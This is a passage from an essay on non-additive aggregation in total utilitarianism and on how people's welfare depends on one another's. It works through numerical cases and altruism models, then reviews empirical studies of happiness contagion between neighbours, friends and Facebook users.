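# Does total utilitarianism need more than a sum? Non-additive aggregation and the effects people have on one another

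## The sum and the objection to it

Total utilitarianism is the view that one outcome is better than another when the people in it have more welfare in total. Like other utilitarian theories, it judges actions and policies by how well they make lives go. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham called the community a "fictitious body" composed of individual persons, and took its interest to be "the sum of the interests of the several members who compose it".

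Critics object that people affect one another's lives. A child's illness distresses the whole household, and one person's misery saddens the neighbours. If so, it seems that we cannot find the worth of a community by valuing each life alone and adding up the results.

Total utilitarianism adds up welfare, also called well-being, which is how well a person's life goes for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry notes that welfare is broader than health, which is at most one part of it, and distinct from moral or aesthetic value. Philosophers disagree about whether welfare consists in pleasure, satisfied desires or a longer list of goods, and a total utilitarian can hold any of these views. But the theory needs each person's welfare to be a number, and a 6 must mean the same for Ann as for Bob. Positive numbers stand for lives worth living and negative numbers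 for lives that are bad for the people who live them. A person's number already includes other people's effects on that person's life, so if Ann's troubles upset Bob, Bob's number includes the upset.

An aggregation function is a rule that turns everyone's welfare levels into one number for the value of the whole outcome. For n people with welfare levels w1 to wn, the total utilitarian's rule is

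V = w1 + w2 + ... + wn

and the outcome with the higher V is better. Bader, in *Person-affecting utilitarianism*, points out that this formula is less complete than it looks. It fixes the form of the calculation and leaves open what kind of value goes into it: what is good for each person, or what each person's happiness contributes to the goodness of the world.

### Four small cases

Four cases with made-up numbers are enough to show where the sum agrees with most people's judgement and where it does not.

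| Case | Options | Totals |
|---|---|---|
| Sad neighbour | Ann and Bob at (4, 10), or at (4, 8) | 14 against 12 |
| Unequal pair | Two people at (10, 10), or the same two at (2, 19) | 20 against 21 |
| Large population | 10 people at 10, or 2,000 people at 0.1 | 100 against 200 |
| Addition | 10 people at 10, plus either one person at -1 or two people at 1 | 99 against 102 |

In the sad-neighbour case, Ann and Bob both start at 10, and then a misfortune brings Ann down to 4. If Bob lives elsewhere, he stays at 10. If he lives next door, her sadness brings him down to 8. The total is 2 lower when he lives next door, which is the amount her sadness lowers his wellbeing. We can also rank the two outcomes without addition, using the Pareto principle that an option is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one. Ann is at 4 either way, and Bob is better off living elsewhere. The sum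 always satisfies this principle, because raising one number and lowering none raises the total.

The Pareto principle can't settle the comparison with the unequal pair, where one person loses 8 and the other gains 9. The total rises by 1, so the total utilitarian has to call (2, 19) the better outcome. The loser ends up close to zero, but that doesn't affect the calculation, and many people find this hard to accept.

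More people object to the large-population case. A thousand people at 0.1 have the same total as ten people at 10, and adding anyone else whose welfare is even slightly positive makes the larger population better. The general version is the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of very happy people, some much larger population of lives barely worth living is better. *Repugnant Conclusion* (Arrhenius 2013) gives the philosopher Derek Parfit's original 1984 wording, which starts from at least ten billion people, all with a very high quality of life. Parfit's *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* explains the arithmetic with bottles of milk. Two bottles that are each more than half full hold more than one full bottle, and if this step is repeated often enough, the most milk may be in an enormous heap of bottles with one drop in each. A footnote in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value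 Imprecision* traces the implication to Henry Sidgwick, himself a utilitarian, who noted it in 1874.

In the addition case, adding one person with a bad life lowers the total from 100 to 99, while adding two people with mildly good lives raises it to 102. Most people would also rank the second option higher. The case matters because some of the rules that avoid the Repugnant Conclusion rank the first option higher.

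### Whether the numbers can be added at all

One objection to the table applies even if people have no effect on one another. Economists and decision theorists describe a person's preferences with a utility function, which has no natural scale, so multiplying it by a billion leaves the preferences it describes unchanged. Nothing in the first person's preferences therefore rules out doubling their numbers in the unequal pair. The options then become (20, 10) and (4, 19), the totals become 30 and 23, and the ranking reverses. On this view, total utilitarianism only looks simple because its formula leaves out the hard part, choosing a scale for each person, which has already been done arbitrarily.

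The theory of rational choice does not justify the sum either. There are good arguments that a rational agent should maximise the expected value of some utility function, and people sometimes infer total utilitarianism from them. But those arguments do not restrict which outcomes get higher utility. Someone who would rather see a trillion ecstatic people than a septillion subsistence farmers is just as consistent as someone with the opposite preference.

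The criticism is right about utility functions that only describe preferences. Total utilitarians can answer that they are adding welfare, and that we compare welfare between people all the time, as when a parent judges which child is having the harder year. *The Sum of Well-Being* (Nebel 2023) examines what this answer commits them to. Adding lengths makes sense because we can lay two rods end to end, and the length of the result is the sum of the two. Adding welfare in that sense would require a comparable way of joining lives or parts of lives. Nebel tries joining stretches of time within a life, then whole lives led side by side or one after another, then statements about what is good, and finds that each approach carries highly controversial commitments about the good.

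Bader observes that a total utilitarian needs only differences in welfare to be meaningful when comparing outcomes for a fixed set of people, but also needs a meaningful zero when comparing populations of different sizes. Suppose that in the four cases the true zero lies 0.2 higher than we thought, so that everyone's number drops by 0.2. Both totals for the unequal pair fall by 0.4, and their order stays the same. In the large-population case the order reverses, because the ten happy people now total 98 and the 2,000 others total -200.

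This is a reason to be cautious about any verdict that depends on where zero lies, including the Repugnant Conclusion, but it is no reason to prefer a more complicated function to the sum. The average welfare of Ann and Bob is half their total, so an arbitrary scale makes their average as arbitrary as their total.

### Connected people

Even if the numbers are in order, the objection about connection is still a serious one. Ten isolated neurons plausibly have no moral worth, and a brain of a hundred billion neurons has a great deal, so a brain's worth depends on how its neurons connect and is not the sum of what they are worth separately. But a society is also a connected structure, made up of several billion brains in constant communication, and it would be odd if connection mattered so much within a brain and not at all between brains.

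G. E. Moore had given the thought its classic form in 1903, in "The Subject-Matter of Ethics", the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica*. He wrote that the value of a whole "bears no regular proportion to the sum of the values of its ...". His example is someone's awareness of a beautiful object. The object has little or no value if nobody is aware of it, and awareness alone has little value, since we are aware of all sorts of dull things. Yet awareness of something beautiful is very good, far better than the sum of those two values. Moore called such wholes organic, and warned that assuming the value of two things together is always the sum of their separate values would lead to the grossest errors in ethics.

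The brain argument is weaker than it looks. A neuron has no welfare, so there is nothing to sum until neurons form a being whose life can go well or badly. Connecting Ann and Bob creates no third being of that kind, unless a community is more than Bentham's fictitious body. Moore's argument is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on a third being. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* acknowledges that many philosophers endorse his principle of organic unities, but casts doubt on it. Even if Moore was right about wholes, it does not follow that sad neighbours are an example of what he had in mind, and he gave the reason himself.

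### Inputs or function

Moore noticed that people who called something an organic whole often confused two ideas. One is that the parts depend on one another causally, as the organs of a living body do, so that if one fails, others fail. The other is that the whole has more value than its parts have in total. Either can hold without the other. The parts of a picture do not keep one another in existence as organs do, but the picture may still be worth much more than its parts.

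The same distinction, between a function and its inputs, settles much of the dispute about the sum. An *interpersonal effect* is a change in one person's welfare caused by another person's welfare or situation. Suppose Ann's sadness lowers Bob's welfare from 10 to 8, and so lowers the total from 14 to 12. This changes an input, and the function doesn't need to change. Ann may then feel worse because Bob does, which makes the inputs harder to work out, but they are still inputs. A critic may instead think that the pattern matters in its own right, so that two lives standing in a certain relation are worth more or less than the sum of their welfare levels. That is a claim about the function, and no change to Bob's number can express it.

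To find out which claim a critic is making, we can hold each person's welfare fixed, with all effects included, and change only the relation between them. In one outcome, Ann is at 4 and Bob is at 8 because he is sad for her. In the other, Ann is at 4 and Bob is at 8 because he has a toothache. The total is 12 in both. A critic who thinks these outcomes differ in value, perhaps because Bob's sympathy is good beyond what it does for either of them, disagrees with the sum. If the critic meant only that sadness spreads, there is no disagreement, because the welfare levels already include that effect.

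Some of the objection's appeal probably comes from adding the wrong thing. Private welfare is the part of a person's welfare that does not depend on anyone else's. The sum of private welfare is 14 whether or not Bob lives next door. That total is wrong because it includes 10 for a man whose welfare is 8. The opposite mistake is to enter 8 and then subtract another 2 because the neighbours are unhappy, which counts the same sadness twice.

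Harder cases can involve both sorts of claim. Suppose that rescuers can save 1,000 people or 1,001, with the same average quality of life in each group, and that the 1,000 include all 300 surviving members of the Awá, an Indigenous people of Brazil. The 1,001 come from much larger groups whose cultures will survive regardless. Adding up only the lives saved favours the 1,001. Someone who would save the 1,000 might argue that the end of a culture impoverishes other people, now and later. Those losses are inputs to the sum, and including them may well make the total favour the 1,000. But someone might also hold that the loss of the Awá would be bad even if it affected no one else's life, and the sum cannot include that kind of badness.

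### Linear, additive, separable

A critic who does mean to reject the function still has to decide which of its properties to reject, because the plain sum has several and people often treat them as one.

The sum is linear: a unit of welfare adds the same amount to V whoever receives it and however well off they are. It is also additive, which is a weaker property. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, define an additive view as one that puts each person's welfare w through some function f and adds up the results:

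V = f(w1) + f(w2) + ... + f(wn)

Total utilitarianism uses f(w) = w. Critical-level utilitarians use f(w) = w - c, where c is a level that a new life must exceed before adding it improves the outcome. With c = 1, the large-population case scores 90 for the ten happy people and -1,800 for the 2,000 others, so the Repugnant Conclusion does not follow. Prioritarians, who hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, choose an f that rises more and more slowly as w increases. The square root is one example, provided nobody is below zero. In the unequal-pair case, (10, 10) then scores about 6.3 and (2, 19) about 5.8, which reverses the sum's ranking.

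On both views, Ann's contribution to the value of the outcome depends only on her own welfare, as it does in the plain sum. So someone who finds the total utilitarian's answer on the unequal pair or the large population hard to accept has a reason to doubt that the sum is linear, but not yet a reason to doubt that value is additive. People who discuss the sad neighbour tend to overlook this and treat every awkward result of total utilitarianism as support for the idea that lives interact.

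In a non-additive function, a person's contribution depends on other people's welfare or on how many people there are. The average is the familiar example. Adding someone at welfare 5 raises the average if everyone else is at 2 and lowers it if everyone else is at 10. Under averaging, then, the value of one life depends on the others, even if the people live on different continents and never hear of one another.

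The remaining property is separability, the condition that when we rank two options, we can ignore people who are the same in both. Every additive function is separable. Tarsney and Thomas note that a view can be separable without being additive, but none of the non-additive views they examine is separable. So for most purposes, a critic who builds the value of connection into the aggregation function must accept the surprising claim that which of two options is better can depend on people the choice does not affect.

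## Welfare that depends on other people's welfare

The other way to account for people's effects on one another is to keep the aggregation function as it is and work out each person's welfare more carefully. In the sad-neighbour case, Ann fell to 4, Bob fell to 8, and the calculation stopped there. In a real friendship, Bob's low mood would lower Ann's further, which would lower Bob's again, and it isn't obvious where or whether this would end. Economists who study altruism within families have a standard model of this feedback.

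Write v for a person's private welfare, which might come from their health, say, or their dinner. On top of that, they gain a fraction of the welfare of each person they care about. Let the fraction be 0.2 for both Ann and Bob:

U(Ann) = v(Ann) + 0.2 × U(Bob)

U(Bob) = v(Bob) + 0.2 × U(Ann)

U is a person's *final* welfare, the number that total utilitarians add up. Ann's welfare depends on Bob's final welfare, so if his friends at work cheer him up, hers rises somewhat too.

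Putting the second equation into the first gives U(Ann) = v(Ann) + 0.2 × v(Bob) + 0.04 × U(Ann), and so

U(Ann) = (v(Ann) + 0.2 × v(Bob)) / 0.96

with the same formula for Bob, names swapped. If both have private welfare of 10, each ends up at 12.5 and the total is 25. Now let a misfortune cut Ann's private welfare to 4. Her final welfare is 6.25, Bob's is 11.25, and the total is 17.5. A private loss of 6 has cost 7.5, of which Ann bears 6.25 and Bob 1.25.

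We get the same answer by following the sadness back and forth between Ann and Bob. Ann loses 6, so Bob loses 1.2. That makes Ann lose another 0.24, which makes Bob lose another 0.048, and the later losses are too small to matter. The losses never strictly end, but their sum is finite.

### More than two people

With more people, we can keep the fractions in a square table, A, which has one row and one column for each person. Ann's row lists the fraction of everyone else's welfare that reaches her. Ann's column lists the fraction of her welfare that reaches each of them. The diagonal is all zeros, because nobody is their own neighbour. If U and v now stand for the lists of everyone's final and private welfare, the whole set of equations is

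U = v + AU

and the solution is

U = (I - A)^(-1) v

where I is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which leaves any list unchanged. When the fractions are small enough, the inverse is just the back-and-forth written as a series:

(I - A)^(-1) = I + A + A² + A³ + ...

The I stands for private welfare, A for the direct effects people have on one another, and A² for effects that pass through one other person. For Ann and Bob, A² has 0.04 on the diagonal, which is the fraction of each person's private welfare that returns to them through the other. *Affective interdependence and welfare* (Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis, 2023) solves the same system for fractions that can differ between people and can be negative, so it covers spite as well as affection. If the first person gains a fraction a of the second's welfare and the second gains a fraction b of the first's, the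 0.96 becomes 1 - ab.

### When there is one sensible answer

The solution isn't always meaningful. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, studied when a system like this gives each person a unique level of utility, and showed that well-behaved systems can be analysed with the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices. In I - A, every diagonal entry is 1 and the other entries are the fractions with their signs reversed. The diagonal is dominant if, in every row, the 1 is larger than the sum of the other entries' absolute values. Roughly, then, the fractions of other people's welfare that reach any one person have to sum to less than 1. If no one's fractions sum to more than 0.8, each round of echoes is at most 0.8 times the size of the last, and the whole series can't exceed five times the original shock.

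The condition is only rough as stated because we can rescale people's welfare before checking the rows. Suppose Romeo gains 2 for every unit of Juliet's welfare, while she gains a quarter of a unit for every unit of his. His row sums to 2, which is too much without rescaling. If we measure his welfare in units three times as large, the fractions become 2/3 and 3/4, and both rows pass. This works because an effect that goes from him to her and back shrinks by half each time. We rescale only to check that a solution exists, and adding Romeo's welfare to Juliet's still requires the original units. The theory also extends to endless lists of people, which Bergstrom used for families in which each generation cares about the next. If everyone in an unending family line gains 0.2 of their parent's welfare and 0.2 of their child's, each row sums to 0.4, so the condition holds.

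Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, give three examples of problems that can arise when people's welfare depends on each other's. In the first, Ann's welfare is 1 plus Bob's, and Bob's is 1 plus Ann's. Each would have to be better off than the other, so there is no solution. In another, each person's welfare is the square root of the other's, and there are two solutions, with both people at 0 or both at 1. A loving couple could therefore be happy together or miserable together even if everything else in their lives were the same.

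The third example looks the most ordinary. Each person's welfare is their private welfare plus twice the other person's welfare, and there is exactly one solution. If Ann and Bob both have private welfare of 10, they both have welfare of -10, and raising either one's private welfare makes both worse off. The economist David Pearce, quoted by Ray and Vohra, explained why we shouldn't believe this solution. If Ann's private welfare drops by 1, Bob's welfare drops by 2, which lowers Ann's by another 4, and so on. The losses grow without limit, so people responding to one another would never arrive at the solution.

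When one person loves and the other hates, their welfare levels can have a unique solution that is unstable. Heifetz and colleagues need only ab < 1 for the solution to be unique, so ab can be any negative number. Suppose Ann gains 2 for each unit of Bob's welfare and Bob loses 1 for each unit of hers, so that ab = -2. There is one solution, but if either of them slightly misjudges how the other is doing, their repeated corrections take them further and further from it. The solution is stable only if ab lies between -1 and 1.

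None of this is an argument for a different aggregation function. The average, or a function that gives priority to the worse off, depends on final welfare levels just as the sum does, and none of them can be calculated when those levels don't exist. In the square-root example the total is either 0 or 2, and which one the couple reach depends on facts about the couple. Vásquez and Weretka (2020), in *Affective empathy in non-cooperative games*, treat such dependence as a form of emotional contagion and allow for several equilibria. They show that at least one equilibrium always exists and that, special cases aside, there are only finitely many.

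### Does concern add to welfare or replace it?

The figure of 7.5 depends on the assumption that Ann's concern for Bob is added to everything else in her life. Later models of altruistic preferences handle this differently.

In the simplest alternative, people care only about one another's private welfare, so there is no circularity. *Altruism Design in Networked Public Goods Games* (2021) uses a model of this kind.

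A player's utility there combines "egocentric" payoffs, the player's own and those of other players. With a fraction of 0.2, Ann and Bob start at 12 each, and when Ann's private welfare falls to 4 they end up at 6 and 10.8. The same work notes that models with circular concern can be transformed into this one. In Ann and Bob's case, Ann's final welfare in the circular model is (v(Ann) + 0.2 × v(Bob)) / 0.96, which is her welfare in the simple model divided by 0.96. She therefore ranks outcomes the same way in both models, and her choices can't show which is right. Yet the total falls by 7.5 in the circular model and by 7.2 in the simple one. The objection about arbitrary scales applies here too, because preferences alone don't settle how much sympathy adds to the total.

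Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, keep the circularity but make each person's weights sum to 1. Ann's value is 0.8 times her private value plus 0.2 times Bob's full value, which includes his altruism. The decision analysts Bell and Keeney had argued that altruists should count only each other's private values, because anything more leads to double counting and an endless regress. Simon and colleagues reply that we can solve the equations directly, as we did above, without following the regress.

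| How Ann and Bob affect each other | Private welfare (10, 10) | Private welfare (4, 10) | Fall in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 10 and 10 | 4 and 10 | 6 |
| Each adds 0.2 of the other's private welfare | 12 and 12 | 6 and 10.8 | 7.2 |
| Each adds 0.2 of the other's final welfare | 12.5 and 12.5 | 6.25 and 11.25 | 7.5 |
| 0.8 of own private welfare, 0.2 of the other's final welfare | 10 and 10 | 5 and 9 | 6 |

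In the last row, the private loss of 6 lowers total welfare by exactly 6, because concern moves part of the loss from Ann to Bob without adding to it. Simon and colleagues model preferences and don't rank outcomes for society, so adding up their numbers goes further than they do. In the standard model, introducing two contented hermits to each other creates 5 units of welfare. If concern for others instead displaces concern for one's own affairs, the introduction creates none. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and how strong the effects are is an empirical question. The rest of the calculations here use the standard model, which is more favorable to the idea that connection matters.

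### A weighted sum of private welfare

Whatever the fractions, the sum of final welfare is still a sum. In the standard model we can also write it in terms of private welfare:

V = m1v1 + m2v2 + ... + mnvn

Each weight m is the amount by which the total rises when that person's private welfare rises by 1. For Ann and Bob, both weights are 1.25. In general, your weight is 1 plus a contribution from each person who cares about you. Each contribution is the fraction of a change in your welfare that reaches that person, multiplied by their own weight. So your weight depends on who cares about you, and on who cares about them. If nobody cares about you, your weight is 1, however much you care about others.

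Take a star-shaped network, in which Carla has four neighbours who each exchange a fraction of 0.2 with her and have no contact with one another. Write c for Carla's weight and e for a neighbour's. Then

c = 1 + 4 × 0.2 × e

e = 1 + 0.2 × c

which gives c = 1.8 / 0.84, or about 2.14, and e = 1.2 / 0.84, or about 1.43. A hermit's weight is 1. When Carla's private welfare rises by 1, she ends up about 1.19 better off and each neighbour gains about 0.24. When a neighbour's private welfare rises by 1, that neighbour gains about 1.05, Carla gains 0.24, and the three others gain about 0.05 each, although they have never met the person whose luck improved. Simon and colleagues point out that this kind of effect between strangers can't arise with only two people.

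They also have a version in which people care about a group rather than about one another individually. The group is treated as an artificial extra member whose success depends partly on how its members are doing. If four members each exchange a fraction of 0.2 with the group, and the group has no private welfare of its own, the equations are the same as for the star, with the group in Carla's place. The total differs because a total utilitarian adds up only the four members, which gives each member's private welfare a weight of about 1.19. Adding the group's welfare too would raise the weight to 1.43, but it would count what Bentham called a "fictitious body" as a fifth person.

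Unequal weights can change which outcome is best. Heifetz and colleagues adapt an example from Bergstrom's *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue*, in which Romeo and Juliet love spaghetti and each other. Suppose each lover's private welfare is the square root of the spaghetti they eat, and use the unequal weights from before, with Romeo gaining 2 for each unit of Juliet's welfare and Juliet gaining a quarter for each unit of his. If they eat one portion each, Romeo's final welfare is 6 and Juliet's is 2.5. But a unit of private welfare adds 6 to the total if it goes to Juliet and 2.5 if it goes to Romeo, so the total is highest when she eats about 1.7 portions and he eats about 0.3. Romeo's final welfare then rises to about 6.3 and Juliet's to about 2.9. Both are better off than with equal portions, even though Romeo eats less, so this split is better by the Pareto principle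 as well as by the sum.

When everyone's weight is the same, as with Ann and Bob, adding up private welfare ranks outcomes for a fixed set of people exactly as adding up final welfare does. This is useful in practice because private welfare is easier to ask about. *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (2006) argues for using private valuations in cost-benefit analysis whenever people's concern for others respects those others' private preferences. Sympathy increases a project's costs as well as its benefits, because the costs also fall on people whom others care about. But when weights are as unequal as Carla's and a hermit's, total private welfare and total final welfare can rank two options differently.

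### Do well-connected people matter more?

Suppose a doctor has one dose of a medicine that would add 1 to Carla's private welfare or 2 to that of Hugo, a hermit. Total welfare rises by 2.14 if Carla gets the dose and by 2 if Hugo does, so a total utilitarian gives it to Carla, even though it would directly benefit Hugo twice as much. This seems to contradict the utilitarian claim that everyone counts equally.

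Total utilitarians can reply that a unit of final welfare counts the same whoever has it. Carla herself gains only 1.19 from the dose, which is less than Hugo's 2, but her four neighbours gain another 0.95 between them. Her weight of 2.14 measures the total good the dose does if she gets it. The numbers would be the same without any sympathy if Carla drove the bus that takes her neighbours to work and each of them gained about 0.24 when she recovered. Someone who objects to treating the popular woman first should also object to treating the bus driver first, and the objection is then to counting side effects at all, whatever causes them.

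I think the reply succeeds against the charge that the sum values some people more than others.

 

This still leaves Hugo with a grievance. His claim on the medicine is weaker because nobody is fond of him, and lonely people are often badly off already. A prioritarian function of final welfare partly answers this grievance, because it gives his claim extra weight if he is worse off than Carla, though not if he is a contented hermit.

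The size of the weights is a better target for criticism than their existence. If Carla has 20 neighbours instead of four, her weight rises to 25 and each neighbour's rises to 6. With 25 neighbours, the solution breaks down. Nobody's dinner matters 25 times as much as a hermit's because of its effect on other people's moods, so a fixed fraction per neighbour can't be right for people who know many others. If Carla instead divides a total concern of 0.8 among her 20 neighbours, her weight is about 6 and theirs is about 1.2. Her weight is still high because all 20 still feel a fifth of whatever happens to her.

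Bergstrom (1970) observed in *A Scandinavian Consensus Solution for Efficient Income Distribution Among Nonmalevolent Consumers* that if two people care about a third, a gift from one also benefits the other, so the third person's income is like a public good to them both. Suppose that one more unit of private welfare for Carla is worth 0.2 to each of two friends, and that providing it would cost 0.3. Neither friend would pay for it alone, but both would gain if they split the cost. The sum includes both friends' gains, while a friend deciding alone considers only their own.

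Fractions can also be negative, and then a weight can fall below zero. If six neighbours each lose 0.2 whenever a man they detest gains 1, and he is indifferent to them, a unit of private welfare for him lowers the total by 0.2. The plain sum of final welfare would therefore be higher if he had a worse dinner. Ray and Vohra's main theorem doesn't rule this out. They prove that if people affect one another only through their welfare levels, and the system is well behaved, then any set of choices where nobody can gain by changing only their own choice is Pareto optimal. The detested man eating well is Pareto optimal, because any other arrangement would be worse for him, but it doesn't give the highest total. Many people will conclude that the sum should leave out his neighbours' spite, which is a claim about what to count as welfare.

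### When the weights stop being fixed

The weighted sum of private welfare requires the fractions to be constant. If they vary with people's circumstances, so do the weights, and no single set of weights applies in every case.

In one of Heifetz and colleagues' examples, two people's feelings about each other depend on their own actions. Each picks an action between -1 and 1 and gains a fraction of the other's welfare equal to half that number, so positive actions go with sympathy and negative ones with spite. If both choose freely, they settle on actions of about 0.75, which makes the fraction about 0.38. With the fractions held at that level, a unit of either person's base utility (the counterpart of private welfare) adds 1.6 to the total. If both can choose only negative actions, the fraction settles at about -0.34, and a unit adds only 0.75. In an example from Ray and Vohra, the average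 welfare of a person's reference group acts as an aspiration that changes the return on the person's own efforts.

Other forms of dependence are nonlinear but leave the total additive in private welfare. Suppose Bob loses half a unit for every unit by which Ann's private welfare falls below 5. If Ann drops from 10 to 4, Bob loses 0.5. If she then drops from 4 to -2, he loses another 3. Ann's private welfare no longer has a fixed weight, but the total is still additive because her contribution, including her effect on Bob, doesn't depend on his private welfare.

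That stops being true if Bob's own situation affects how he responds. Green (2019), in *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity*, gives the example of an envious person, who may welcome small gains for people poorer than he is and resent them for people who are richer. Green shows that preferences like these can't be written as a sum with one term for each person's interests. Exhaustion has the same effect. Suppose Bob takes on 0.2 of Ann's welfare while his own private welfare is at least 5, but is too exhausted to respond to hers below that. Ann isn't affected by Bob. If her private welfare falls from 10 to 4, the total falls by 7.2 when Bob's private welfare is 10, but by only 6 when his is 4.

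Suppose the alternative to Ann's loss is a loss of 7 to Hugo. When Bob is doing well, Hugo's loss is less bad, since 7 is less than 7.2. When Bob is exhausted, Ann's loss is less bad. Bob's private welfare is the same whichever of them suffers, yet it decides the ranking, so someone who recorded only private welfare would conclude that separability fails and that value isn't additive. Recording final welfare removes this apparent failure, because the choice does affect Bob. When he is doing well, Ann's loss lowers his final welfare by 1.2, while Hugo's doesn't change it.

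## What studies find about happy and unhappy neighbours

The 0.2 in these calculations is invented. *Dynamic spread of happiness in a large social network* (Fowler and Christakis, 2008) is the best-known attempt to measure how much people's happiness depends on other people's. Fowler and Christakis tracked 4,739 people from 1983 to 2003 using data from the Framingham Heart Study, which began following residents of a Massachusetts town in 1948. Participants had named relatives and close friends who could help staff trace them between examinations. Many of those relatives and friends were in the study too, so Fowler and Christakis could check whether people became happier when someone close to them did.

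They measured happiness with four questions about the past week: how often someone had felt hopeful about the future, been happy, enjoyed life and felt as good as other people. People counted as happy only if they gave the best possible answer to all four, which about 60% did.

| Who became happy | Rise in the other person's chance of being happy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Next-door neighbour | 34% | 7% to 70% |
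| Friend living within a mile | 25% | 1% to 57% |
| Sibling living within a mile | 14% | 1% to 28% |
| Spouse at the same address | 8% | 0.2% to 16% |

Coworkers had no significant effect, and neither did neighbours elsewhere on the same block. For friends, the estimate was 42% within half a mile (6% to 95%) and 22% within two miles (2% to 45%). Beyond two miles, it could not be distinguished from zero.

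These are relative increases, so a rise of 34% takes someone from a chance of 60% to one of about 80%. At the top of the interval, the same person's chance would be 102%. The estimate for neighbours is imprecise partly because only a tenth of the participants had an immediate neighbour in the study. The estimated effect of a neighbour is also four times that of a spouse, which is strange, but the two intervals overlap, so the difference may be chance. Fowler and Christakis suggest that people take emotional cues more from their own sex, and every couple in the sample was a man and a woman.

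The evidence is weaker for unhappy neighbours than for happy ones. Each happy contact raised a person's chance of being happy by about 9% and each unhappy contact lowered it by about 7%, but only the number of happy contacts stayed significant in every version of the analysis.

### Influence or similarity

Friends can be alike without affecting each other. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because both have recently had an injury. The injury also changes their weight, so it looks as if one student's weight affected the other's. Friends and neighbours also share surroundings, so a whole street may become unhappy at once if a local employer closes.

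Fowler and Christakis tried to rule out both explanations. They adjusted for each person's happiness at the previous examination, and for the other person's. They also argued that shared surroundings can't easily explain an effect that is strong next door and absent a few doors away. Finally, they looked at who had named whom as a friend. If Ann names Bob and he doesn't name her, his happiness probably matters more to her than hers does to him, whereas a factory closure would affect them equally. The estimates followed this pattern, at 63% for nearby friends who named each other, 25% for a friend the person had named, and 12% for a friend who had named the person. But the interval for the first runs from 12% to 148% and for the last from -13% to 47%, so the order is weak evidence.

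Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that the argument can fail even when the estimates are precise. They simulated a network in which people with similar hidden traits were more likely to be friends, and in which only a person's own trait drove their behaviour, so nobody influenced anybody. A friend's past behaviour still predicted a person's present behaviour, and in one-sided friendships the prediction differed between the two directions. They also proved that hidden similarity and influence can produce the same data, and that adjusting for past behaviour doesn't separate them. Happiness may still spread between people, but to separate influence from similarity, researchers must either observe the traits that link friendship to behaviour or make strong assumptions about how those traits work.

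Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008), in *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches*, ran the standard kind of analysis on traits that friends are unlikely to catch from each other. Their data covered 4,300 to 5,400 adolescents who had named a friend in the same survey. Having a friend with acne multiplied the odds of acne by 1.62, having a friend with headaches multiplied the odds of headaches by 1.47, and each extra centimetre of a friend's height went with an extra 0.18 centimetres of one's own. When they adjusted for the friends' shared surroundings, all three effects shrank and lost significance. They call the original effects significant, but the confidence intervals for acne (0.91 to 2.89) and headaches (0.93 to 2.33) include 1, the value for no effect. Only the height result is clearly significant, but it is enough to cast doubt on the method, because a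 reliable method shouldn't find that tall friends make people taller.

The Framingham figures suggest that similarity explains much of the link between people's happiness and that of their contacts. People were about 15% more likely to be happy if a direct contact was happy, 10% if a contact's contact was, and 6% at three steps. If happiness passed from person to person and about 15% of the effect carried over at each step, we would expect roughly 2% at two steps and almost nothing at three. Several chains between the same people would raise those figures, but probably not to 10% and 6%. Happy people living among other happy people would produce this slow decline even if they didn't influence one another.

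### Roommates, Facebook and the rain

Random assignment avoids the problem that people tend to choose others like themselves. *Social Contagion of Mental Health* (2013) studied randomly assigned college roommates and found no significant contagion of mental health overall. It found no evidence that happiness spread, and modest evidence that anxiety and depression did.

Association for Psychological Science's *Risk Factor for Depression Can Be 'Contagious'* describes another roommate study, which measured cognitive vulnerability, a way of thinking that makes depression more likely. New students whose randomly assigned roommate had a high level of it tended to develop more of it, and the effect was still there after six months. Students whose vulnerability rose in the first three months had nearly twice the depressive symptoms of the others at six months. Those students weren't randomly assigned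 to have rising vulnerability, though, so a bad first term could have caused both the rise and the symptoms.

The largest experiment, reported in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014), found the smallest effects. It changed what 689,003 Facebook users saw for a week in January 2012. Some users saw fewer of their friends' posts containing positive words, others saw fewer containing negative words, and control groups lost a similar number of posts at random. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one positive word fewer per thousand, and slightly more negative ones. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effects. The largest difference was a fiftieth of a standard deviation. The study also measured only wording, and people may match the tone of what they read without feeling any different. The journal's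 editor, Verma, later objected in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook might not have properly respected users' right to consent or opt out.

*Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, including Fowler and Christakis, 2014) used rain to test whether emotions spread between Facebook friends. Rain changed the emotional content of people's posts, and also that of posts by their friends in cities where it was dry. Neither shared weather nor a choice of similar friends easily explains that. For each person the rain affected directly, the posts of one to two others changed as well. The effect on each friend could still be tiny. If someone has 150 online friends and each one's mood changes by 1% as much as hers, the changes in their moods add up to one and a half times the change in her own.

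### Richer neighbours

Other people's good fortune can also make us feel worse. *Neighbors as Negatives* (Luttmer, 2005) uses interviews from between 1987 and 1994, in which 8,944 American adults living in couples rated their overall happiness from 1 to 7. Among people with the same income, those whose neighbours earned more reported less happiness.

This effect has the opposite sign to the one in Framingham, but the two studies measure different things. Luttmer's result is about neighbours' earnings, while the fraction in the model is about their welfare. Bob could resent Ann's pay rise and still feel worse when she is sad. In the model, the resentment would lower Bob's private welfare, which can depend on what Ann earns, without changing the fraction.

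Whether richer neighbours go with higher or lower well-being also seems to depend on how close they live. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) matched answers to Gallup surveys in the United States with median incomes in people's ZIP codes and wider metropolitan areas. Well-being was higher where the ZIP code's income was higher, but lower where the metropolitan area's income was higher. One possible reason is that rich people nearby help pay for local schools and parks, while rich people across the city mostly raise the cost of living.

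### Partners, and unhappiness in particular

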